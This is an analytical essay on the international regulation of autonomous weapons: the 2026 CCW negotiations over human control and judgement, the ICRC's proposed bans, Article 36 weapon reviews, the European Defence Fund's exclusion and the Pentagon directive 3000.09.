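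In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). Opponents of "human control" argued that the term does not appear in international humanitarian law (IHL). Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards meet this century's challenges, not whether IHL already uses the term. In September, Pakistan added that care is a standard of conduct, whereas control requires an ability to act. An officer who studies the maps and the weather before launching a munition has taken care, but still cannot control the munition if it has no working boundary, timer or abort link.

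At the final session, in den Bosch proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which meant that "human" described only "judgement" rather than both nouns. The United Kingdom welcomed the change because it regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Israel welcomed it because the older phrase could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that people take every control measure, whether they draw the boundary, set the timer or choose the target profile, and that the new order invites the reading that a machine could control itself. Norway considered the older phrase a major concession already and was very sceptical of reversing it, but was willing to accept the new order if the rest of the text preserved the substance of human control.

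The two phrases are equivalent for a boundary that an officer sets before launch, but they could differ in meaning if the weapon's software changes the boundary during flight. The December draft called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, because software may lawfully update itself within limits people have already set. On the last evening, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the provision allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a person has authorised beforehand.

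### Control over the weapon or over its effects

The ICRC told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC does not consider this a new rule, because IHL already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

A person can control a weapon's effects without controlling the weapon, or the reverse. An officer whose munition is jammed over an uninhabited desert has lost control of the weapon but may still have limited its effects. A pilot who steers a bomb precisely into a building controls the weapon until impact, but cannot control its effects without knowing that families are sheltering in the basement.

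Ireland proposed requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC soon offered a way to meet the objection. If the law requires control over effects, the crew of a ship's gun can exercise much of that control beforehand by deciding what the gun may fire at and where. The ICRC added that some of the draft's measures require only that users be able to take certain steps, not that they take them every time. It also insisted that all the measures must apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary, and said the measures reflect what armed forces already do.

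Norway replied directly to Singapore, reading Ireland's wording to mean that whenever the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon. This causes no difficulty over an empty sea, because nothing relevant is likely to change in the ten seconds before a missile arrives. It would constrain a Patriot battery when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. If a new track might be a returning jet, the crew may have to make a fresh judgement within a minute, and Norway's reading would rule out an automatic mode that left them no way to act on it. Singapore's objection therefore holds against a demand for constant control, but it is much weaker against Norway's version, which may forbid an automatic mode in some places and allow it in others.

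States also disagreed about whether a decision before launch could be enough. The chair's text said that people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL. Norway replied that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but that the duty to take constant care may require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy this wording by making a determination in good faith, even if it could not constrain what the weapon did next.

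Israel objected to the same words for the opposite reason, because they might require a human determination for every use. It proposed to say only that the use must comply with IHL. The control requirement would then add little. An officer who launched a munition blindly and happened to hit only enemy radars could claim to have met the requirement, although the officer might still have broken the separate duty to take precautions.

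### What the September 2026 report left out

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so they are unreliable for comparing them. The list of control measures was paragraph 36 in July, paragraph 38 in the chair's later suggestions and paragraph 37 in the draft of 3 September. On the last evening, Türkiye cited it as paragraph 36.

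| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
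| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned, but in the July 2026 draft | References removed |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and effects | People can understand its use and anticipated effects |

Human Rights Watch reports most of these losses and says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It describes the report as covering only IHL, whereas in den Bosch's phrase was the wider "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United States had proposed. Norway thought this phrase meant much the same as the old wording and would still cover human rights law wherever that applies in war.

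States dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability very late. On 3 September, Armenia still welcomed the safeguards on reliability. That same day, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the paragraph on understanding a weapon as agreed IHL terms or as having a shared meaning, according to a United Nations machine transcript. He tried to keep the terms by adding an explanation, but states left them out of the final report.

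The objection is stronger for explainability than for predictability. A strict explainability requirement could prohibit a ship's gun that relies on a neural network, even if its crew can predict and limit its effects. Predictability is much closer to existing law, because an attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot judge whether the harm will be excessive. States could have dropped explainability and kept predictability.

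The chair gave a different reason for removing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" might have weakened existing obligations, so he left the matter for possible negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision. Türkiye asked that nothing in the report restrict legitimate research, development and industry, or require states to share source code or training data.

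These cuts don't repeal any law, since the report is not binding, but they matter because it is the starting point for the next two years of talks. Engineers decide during development whether a weapon will have an abort link, a reliable boundary and a safe response to jamming, and an officer cannot add them on the day of launch. A text that deals only with use applies after those decisions. The change from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that they can understand it is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also ask only that someone be in a position to understand. It would still be a serious weakness if the only such person were an engineer whom the officer never meets.

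### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The treaty would ban unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC defines as those whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control. It would also ban weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, with limits on the area, duration and scale of their use.

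The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons overlaps with the existing rule on weapons whose effects nobody can limit, though a treaty could make that rule clearer and apply it to development. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law. The draft of this second ban covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, nearly the same wording as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people.

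Neither ban would cover the hypothetical radar-hunting munition, but it would need tight limits. The first ban would probably cover a swarm of drones that kept learning after launch. The second would cover an automatic gun that fired at anyone who crossed a fence, even if its users could predict exactly where and when it would fire and could switch it off at any moment. Someone who cares only about controllability might see no reason to ban that gun.

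The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces might adopt these weapons and armed groups might acquire them. A critic could object that the proposed rule permits a munition that destroys a tank with its crew inside but bans one that shoots a single soldier. The best answer is that a tank is almost always a lawful target, while a machine may be unable to detect that a soldier has surrendered.

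The July draft included neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked states to add both but said the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with those that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

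### What the main states want

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It told a preparatory meeting in September that it had seen no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. It wants discussions to continue in the GGE and considers moving them elsewhere counterproductive.

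The United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control", and its domestic policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement. By September it had apparently softened its opposition to the word "control". Pakistan recalled an American proposal that people should put their judgement into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using a weapon. The United States still resisted a binding treaty. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines, and that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

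Israel considers existing IHL sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. It told the GGE that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide whether to activate it, and need not supervise the weapon at every stage. In its view, control is a possible means of complying with IHL, not a separate rule. It therefore wanted the measures in the text to apply only "where appropriate".

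The United Kingdom holds that people must make the judgements the law requires, and that control measures then put those judgements into effect. It warns that a rule focused on one moment, such as launch, would leave out controls at other stages of a weapon's life. In a statement, it welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate with broad support within the CCW, but did not call for a binding treaty.

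China supports what it calls the continuous development of rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists it among 40 countries calling for new law, with the note "on use only". Law limited to use would leave states free to develop and build the weapons. China also proposed a very narrow definition in 2018, covering only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, describes China's position as calculated ambiguity, because it says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

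Supporters of a treaty want negotiations with a deadline. Austria says that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that another mandate only to deliberate will not settle the remaining disputes, according to a United Nations machine transcript. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for one year to negotiate a protocol. Varella reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during the March session. By September it had reached 76, including 70 members of the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 members, but the convention makes decisions by consensus.

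Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, studied this deadlock using a new dataset and text analysis. Several great powers consistently opposed new rules, and weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. Geith concludes that this combination makes it harder for states to trade concessions, which is how they usually move closer when they need consensus. If so, a growing coalition adds political pressure but does not by itself bring an agreement closer.

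### The October vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. According to the ICRC, the vote took place in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, though some newspapers call it a vote of the General Assembly itself. The resolution is a political demand and cannot oblige the CCW to act. Only 76 states had said in September that they were ready for a binding treaty on the GGE's text, so the vote does not show that all 163 are.

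The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The United States had proposed in October that states spend five years on a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports.

Early on 21 November the conference agreed that the GGE would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference's president as saying that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots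 called it a "watered-down mandate", and Anews reports that the ICRC considered it a missed opportunity.

The result is a modest advance on the previous Review Conference in 2021, when states agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings the following year. The goal of the new mandate is an instrument, and the group starts from a text that every member accepted. But opponents have two more years before they must say whether they will accept binding rules, and any one of them can still block such rules because decisions require consensus.

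Press accounts differ on which governments resisted regulation and what they opposed. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names only the United States and Russia and says they opposed a binding agreement. CNA reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. In 2021 Human Rights Watch had also named India. Africanews' description is too broad, since all CCW members had accepted a report in September that calls for control and human judgement. The narrower claim that these governments opposed binding rules better fits their own statements.

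The October vote is firmer evidence of opposition than any of these accounts because it recorded how each state voted. In a body that works by consensus, governments can weaken a text in private consultations or stay silent while another state objects. It is therefore hard to tell from the November result alone whether Israel or India would have blocked a negotiating mandate if the United States and Russia had agreed to one.

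Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021. Other states had already done this for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A single government could not block the new treaty, and supporters could include the two bans that the ICRC wants. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.

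## Legal review of weapons during research, development and purchase

International lawyer Rain Liivoja writes in the *AWS Legal Review Series* on Articles of War, a US Military Academy blog, that the states that spoke most about legal reviews of weapons in the early GGE talks also firmly opposed binding new rules. They argued that the law already provided a check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to examine a new weapon and decide whether its use would be unlawful. The duty covers research and development, although the GGE's September 2026 report no longer mentions those stages. A reviewer who sees a design early enough can point out a missing abort link while engineers can still add one.

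### Who has to review weapons

The duty applies to new weapons, means and methods of warfare during their "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The state must determine whether using them would violate the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, "in some or all circumstances". It must keep a weapon out of service if every use would be unlawful, and restrict it if only some uses would be. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that "means" include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. "Methods" are ways of using weapons, such as sending drones in swarms.

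More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, but few are known to comply. The disarmament group Article 36 (2016) put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 30, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* put it at fewer than 20 in 2019. Either figure is less than a fifth of the Protocol's members, though some states may review weapons without saying so. The duty to review weapons also applies to states that only buy them.

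The United States has not joined the Protocol and told the GGE that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. It still reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and did so before the Protocol existed. Israel, which has not joined the Protocol either, calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not say that customary law requires them.

The ICRC argues that states outside the Protocol have a duty to review weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees, but considers this duty narrower than Article 36's. It requires a review only before a weapon enters service, and only against IHL, whereas Article 36 requires review from the first study onward and also covers human rights and environmental law. A state bound only by the narrower duty could finish designing a weapon before reviewing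 whether it was legal.

States also differ on what to review. Buchan argues that targeting software such as Israel's Lavender is a means of warfare, because it helps people choose whom to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. The same recognition software might therefore need an American review if it is built into a munition, but not if an analyst uses it on a computer.

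### Why states rarely publish the results

International law does not require states to publish their reviews, which may contain military performance data and manufacturers' trade secrets. The Netherlands set up a review commission in 1978 and kept its opinions from the public for four decades. In 2019 the commission began to re-examine them, and the ministry then released almost all of them, with some passages blacked out. The ministry now publishes new opinions whenever possible. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, writes in the *AWS Legal Review Series* that manufacturers and armed forces have often already disclosed the supposedly secret facts, and that states can put the rest in a classified annex.

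The Dutch example shows that blanket secrecy is unnecessary, but AI weapons would be harder to write about openly. The most important evidence would show where the recogniser fails, and an enemy could use it to design camouflage and decoys. The conditions of use could also help an enemy. If the radar-hunting munition may not attack within 2.2 kilometres of a home, an enemy who knows this will park radars beside homes.

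### The steps of a review

Article 36 does not set a procedure, as the ICRC notes in its 2006 guide to reviews. A standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander may carry one out. In practice, a reviewer needs to go through roughly six steps:

1. **Describe the weapon.** The description includes any sensors and software that are integral to an attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile system must consider its targeting sensor.
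2. **Establish the intended use.** The reviewer considers normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.
3. **Collect the evidence.** This includes technical specifications, test results, computer models and medical studies of the injuries the weapon causes.
4. **Apply the law.** The reviewer checks for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, then applies the general rules against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons.
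5. **Attach conditions.** If some uses would be unlawful, the reviewer writes restrictions for the rules of engagement or operating procedures.
6. **Decide.** The reviewer approves the weapon, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

Traditional legal reviews do not usually cover distinction, proportionality and precautions in particular attacks, because commanders apply those rules. Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, argues in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that this division of responsibility fails when a weapon performs targeting functions. He proposes an additional "functional review", in which lawyers examine whether the software can perform each function lawfully in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations.

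Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders. Australia's guide lets a reviewer find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

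### The radar-hunting munition under review

Suppose an army submits the version of the hypothetical munition with an imaging sensor. The reviewer records its sensors, software version, geofence, timer and response to jamming. The army intends to use it against air-defence radars, in searches of up to an hour over 100 square kilometres. Engineers supply test results from desert terrain, where the recogniser detected 95 per cent of radars and mistook 1 per cent of other objects for radars.

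No treaty specifically bans the munition, its warhead causes no unusual injuries, and its seeker can direct it at a military target. A traditional review might therefore approve it without examining how often it would attack a tractor instead. A functional review would have to consider that rate, which depends on how many tractors are in the area where the munition is used.

The reviewer could require that at least 90 per cent of the munition's nominations be correct, a figure used here only as an illustration because IHL gives none. If the search area contains ten radars, the munition nominates 9.5 of them on average, so it can make at most about 1.06 false nominations (9.5 is 90 per cent of 10.56). At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the area can contain at most about 105 other objects. An officer with recent reconnaissance images can check before launch whether it contains more, but not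 whether the radars will still be there when the munition arrives.

The reviewer might approve the munition for deserts on that condition, and require it to crash on empty ground if it can no longer determine its position. The reviewer should not approve it for towns without test results from towns. This all depends on the recogniser continuing to perform as it did in the tests.

### What happens when engineers retrain the recogniser

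*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published in Articles of War by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, examines when a software update to an autonomous weapon needs a new legal review. It uses a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stopped recognising them. The fix was a software update, which armed forces might need within hours.

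An enemy could drape netting over its radars to do the same to the hypothetical munition. Suppose the recogniser then detects only 40 per cent of the radars. Engineers retrain it on pictures of netted radars, which raises detection to 90 per cent, but it now also mistakes tractors under tarpaulins for radars. They could make the new version stricter about what it identifies as a radar, but it would then miss more radars. The table assumes ten radars and 105 other objects.

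| Situation | Radars detected | False-alarm rate | Correct nominations | Other objects allowed by the 90% condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 95% | 1% | 90% | 105 |
| Netted radars, old software | 40% | 1% | 79% | 44 |
| Netted radars, retrained software | 90% | 3% | 74% | 33 |
| Netted radars, stricter retrained software | 80% | 1% | 88% | 88 |

The retrained munition finds more than twice as many radars as the old version, but a larger share of its nominations are wrong. An officer who still relied on the limit of 105 objects would be using the munition outside the conditions that justified its approval.

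Existing rules differ on when a change to a weapon requires a new legal review. The Pentagon requires legal reviews of all new or modified weapons. Under US Army rules, the original legal opinion lapses if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. British guidance from 2016, which Buchan quotes, calls for further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify, but modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks would.

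The retrained munition's false-alarm rate has tripled, which is surely a material change in its effects, although someone could call the change minor because the purpose and warhead are the same. Nobody could know that the rate had tripled without testing the new version, so a sensible rule would require new tests after every retraining, and a new legal review if the results fell outside limits set in the original review. It should also require comparing the new results with those at first approval, because a series of small changes could otherwise add up to a large one that no lawyer had considered.

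McKee and Colclough think the US Army's centralised legal review process cannot keep pace with battlefield innovation. They suggest letting unit lawyers conduct preliminary reviews, or reviewing a base system centrally and leaving its modifications to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war. They also propose a board that could fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen them.

A central review of the munition could, for example, set a maximum false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. By the 3/n rule, local testers could support that figure if the new version made no errors on 300 independent objects. The objects would have to include tractors under tarpaulins, because the old test images might not reveal the new mistake. Lawyers close to the fighting may also feel pressure to approve an update their unit urgently needs.

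Netted radars and old software are a harder case for rules that depend on modification, because the share of correct nominations falls from 90 to 79 per cent although nobody has changed the munition. Buchan rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their life, whereas Australia's guide extends review into service. Buchan's reading fits the word "new" in Article 36 better, but Australia's practice is safer for a weapon whose accuracy depends on what the enemy does. Software that keeps learning after launch would be a harder case still, because each review would have to cover everything the software might learn before the next review.

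### Evidence that lawyers cannot produce themselves

A lawyer cannot measure a weapon's false-alarm rate without help. Buchan says reviewers need a good enough grasp of the technology to understand the training and test results, and usually have to work with engineers. He doubts that battlefield commanders and their legal advisers could review complex AI in this way.

Buchan also warns that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if engineers cannot explain why the network produces its outputs. That warning is too pessimistic for a weapon that has been tested across a wide range of the conditions in which it will be used, but it is fair for one that the army wants to use in different conditions.

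Buchan places the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to limit the system to defence, stable surroundings or use under direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the state may have to reject the weapon.

Evidence for a legal review is harder to obtain when a state buys a weapon than when it develops one. The buyer must still conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the seller's opinion or another state's approval. The United Kingdom, for example, reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it. This is a reasonable precaution because the buyer may have joined different treaties or plan to use the weapon in different surroundings.

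A seller may refuse to disclose its code and training data. The buyer can still test the recogniser on its own images, but it cannot tell whether the training data included similar ones, which would inflate the score. The buyer could collect new images where it expects to fight and measure errors there, but it still might not discover that the recogniser relies on the background instead of the vehicle. If the seller later installs an update without explaining it, the buyer's results may no longer apply.

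Testing of this kind is expensive. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a SIPRI paper by Boulanin, recommends that states cooperate and share information to find good practices and reduce the cost. For example, five countries buying the same munition could pool their test images and still make separate legal decisions. They would need to collect the images independently in different places, or all five reviews might miss the same flaw.

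### Proposals to improve reviews

The ICRC recommends that states review a weapon as early as possible, and in any case before use. It also wants experts in fields such as medicine, engineering and the environment to take part. It recommends that states revisit the review if new evidence emerges after the weapon enters service. It has also asked states to consider telling others when a weapon fails its legal review.

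Copeland divides legal review into three stages. Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires, then decide before use whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitor it in service. His functional review also covers the level of human control needed and who is responsible for each function. In March 2024 he reported that Australia had added the method to its guide and would test it over the next 12 to 24 months.

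This method leaves each state to decide how well a machine must perform. Sanders and Copeland (2020) point out in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that international law prescribes no particular method of review. A state could require a recogniser to match or outperform a trained soldier. For a meaningful comparison, it would have to measure how well soldiers identify the same objects in the same conditions.

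Governments have begun to compare their methods. Australia held expert meetings in 2023 and 2024, and *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) records that people from eight states attended the second. The United Kingdom has also convened experts. Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their review procedures and that France has issued instructions for its reviewers. He suggests that better reviews may be the first tangible result of the GGE's work, though an unexpected one.

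The group Article 36 and Harvard's human rights clinic looked for lessons in the regulation of medicines, pesticides and nuclear power. They suggested reviewing weapons in several phases, reopening a review automatically when evidence of harm appears, and giving independent bodies a role in enforcement. These measures would make it harder for a defence ministry to ignore an unfavourable result, but an independent body would need access to secret tests, and many governments would resist granting it.

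### Whether national reviews are enough

One state told the CCW that weapon reviews were designed for the kind of situation autonomous weapons present. This claim has some merit. Reviewers can examine a particular weapon and its test results in far more detail than treaty drafters could, adapt the conditions to a desert or a harbour, and act before anyone is harmed.

Article 36 replies that only governments considering whether to acquire an autonomous weapon would review it. No international body checks their work, and other states have no formal way to object. The group also argues that review teams consist largely of lawyers, who tend to look for explicit bans and may lack the expertise to assess complex systems. It says these teams should not decide how much control over force people may hand to machines.

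The group adds that there is little evidence that reviews have stopped problematic weapons. This point is weaker, because secrecy would also hide refusals, and designers may drop an unlawful feature after an early conversation with a lawyer. But supporters of reviews cannot use unseen refusals as evidence either. Publishing opinions, as the Dutch do, offers a way to find out whether reviews stop such weapons, at least the less sensitive ones.

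The lack of a common standard is a more serious problem. In 2023 the GGE agreed by consensus that reviews must seek to assess whether autonomous weapons "are capable of being used" in conformity with international law. The radar-hunting munition passes that test because an army can use it lawfully in a desert. Reviewing the same evidence, one state could require 90 per cent of the munition's nominations to be correct while another accepted 50 per cent, and both could sincerely conclude that they had complied with the law.

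Liivoja does not consider reviews and new rules to be alternatives. If a treaty banned unpredictable weapons, someone would still have to determine whether a particular weapon was unpredictable, and he expects a treaty would have negligible effect without effective national reviews. The group Article 36 largely agrees that reviews would be important for implementing new rules. It wants a specific legal duty to ensure human control, so that reviewers have a standard to test weapons against.

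Reviews are therefore necessary under either approach, but it is hard to argue that they are enough while most states have no known review procedure and those that do can set their own thresholds in private. A treaty with clear limits would give reviewers a common test, and states that joined it would have to review their existing weapons against the new obligations. But a government could still approve a doubtful weapon in secret unless the treaty also required it to disclose the evidence, at least to inspectors.

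## Control conditions in defence funding, policy and contracts

A reviewer can reject a weapon only after someone has paid for at least a design, but funders, ministries and suppliers can set conditions earlier. A fund can refuse a grant, and a ministry can stop a project before development begins. A buyer can withhold payment after a failed test, and a supplier can forbid customers from using its software in certain weapons. These conditions do not require a treaty, but they bind only people who want the money, the approval or the product.

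### What the European Defence Fund refuses to pay for

The European Defence Fund pays groups of companies and research institutes to develop military technology. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) gives it about €9.5 billion for 2021–2027, a third for research and the rest for development. Article 10(6) bars support for products that applicable international law prohibits. It also bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control when they strike people. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, describes the regulation as the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

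Each phrase in the regulation's wording narrows the exclusion. The regulation does not define "lethal". On an ordinary reading, the word covers only weapons meant to kill, so the Fund could support an automatic gun that fires tear gas at people, however little control its users had.

The phrase "possibility for meaningful human control" concerns what a design allows rather than how it is used. Suppose a drone has one mode in which an operator approves each target and another in which it attacks by itself. Its makers can argue that control is possible because the approval mode exists, even if the army buying the drone never plans to use that mode. An evaluator could reply that control must be possible in every mode in which the drone strikes people. The regulation does not define "meaningful" either, so evaluators face the same uncertainty as the diplomats in Geneva.

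People must be able to control "selection and engagement decisions", so a pilot's ability to steer the aircraft or order it home is not enough. The word "and" suggests that they must control both. If a drone selects a person as a target and its operator has a few seconds to veto the strike, the operator has some control over the engagement but perhaps none over the selection. The drone's makers could argue that vetoing a target is a way of controlling its selection.

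The words "strikes against humans" narrow the exclusion most. They could cover any strike that the users expect to kill people, but they fit attacks aimed at people better. On the narrower reading, the exclusion does not cover the hypothetical radar-hunting munition, which attacks radars, although a strike may kill the radar's crew. The Fund could therefore probably support the munition even if it had no abort link and operated near a city.

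The regulation also allows funding for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". This clearly covers projects such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It is less clear whether the provision covers a gun that fires automatically at people who approach a military base.

| Project | Could the Fund support it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that finds and attacks radars by itself | Probably | It strikes objects |
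| Drone that finds and attacks fighters, with no means of intervention | No | Nobody can control its strikes on people |
| The same drone with an optional approval mode | Disputable | Control is possible but not compulsory |
| Automatic ship's gun against missiles | Yes | It is a defensive countermeasure |
| Software that recommends people as targets | Probably | It is not itself a weapon |

The Fund can still support weapons in general. Its annual programmes must cover "engagement and effectors", and effectors are the parts of a military system that do the damage, such as missiles and guns. The Fund can pay for studies, designs, prototypes, testing and certification. Before bonuses, it pays at most 20 per cent of the cost of a prototype but up to 80 per cent of the cost of testing, which might include tests of a weapon's abort link.

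The exclusion is harder to apply to components. A consortium could use the Fund's money to develop a recogniser for reconnaissance, and an army could later put it into a weapon that the Fund would have refused to support. The companies own the results, and the regulation leaves export policy to the member states.

### How the Commission enforces the exclusion

Applicants assess the ethics of their own projects. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then screens the proposals with help from independent experts. It must reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable, and it writes conditions for sensitive work into the funding agreement. For example, it could make a grant conditional on a working abort link, which would make this general demand for control a contractual duty.

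ENAAT (2025), a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and says the checks are not transparent. Self-assessment is a weak basis for judging control, because applicants want the money and decide how to describe the weapon. ENAAT also notes that no companies were excluded from the 2021 call for proposals under the EU's general financial rules. That may suggest lax screening, but it does not show that the Fund supported a forbidden weapon.

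A new treaty could tighten the rule without an amendment to the regulation. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* reproduces a recital under which eligibility should depend on developments in international law. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people, the bar on products prohibited by applicable international law could cover those weapons even if they allowed human control.

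### Other EU money and the AI Act

Amendments in 2024 and December 2025 changed the Fund's budget and opened it to Ukraine, but did not change the exclusion. The exclusion applies only to this Fund, which runs until the end of 2027. In May 2025 EU governments set up SAFE, a scheme that lends member states up to €150 billion for defence purchases, almost 16 times the Fund's budget. In December 2025 the EU added the €1.5 billion European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP). SAFE and EDIP have their own eligibility rules, so the exclusion in Article 10(6) does not by itself bar either from funding a weapon. A member state can also pay for a weapon from its own budget.

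The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not fill this gap, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. The Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

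Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, software that ranks job applicants must be designed so that people can oversee it and override its output. Because of the exemption, the Act imposes no such duty on software that ranks targets for a missile. However, the word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company also sells a military drone's recogniser to a police force, the police version must comply with the Act.

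### The Pentagon's approval gates

In the United States, the main control requirement is an internal Department of Defense policy. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a revision of a 2012 directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that neither version defines "appropriate levels". American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

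The directive's engineering requirements are more specific. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Designers must reduce the risk of failures that could lead to unintended attacks or loss of control, and guard against tampering and hacking. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

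Under these requirements, the radar-hunting munition would have to be designed to break off if jamming left it unable to determine whether it was still inside its search area, because an operator could not guide it over the jammed link. However, the directive does not require an abort link on every weapon, and it does not forbid any category of weapon.

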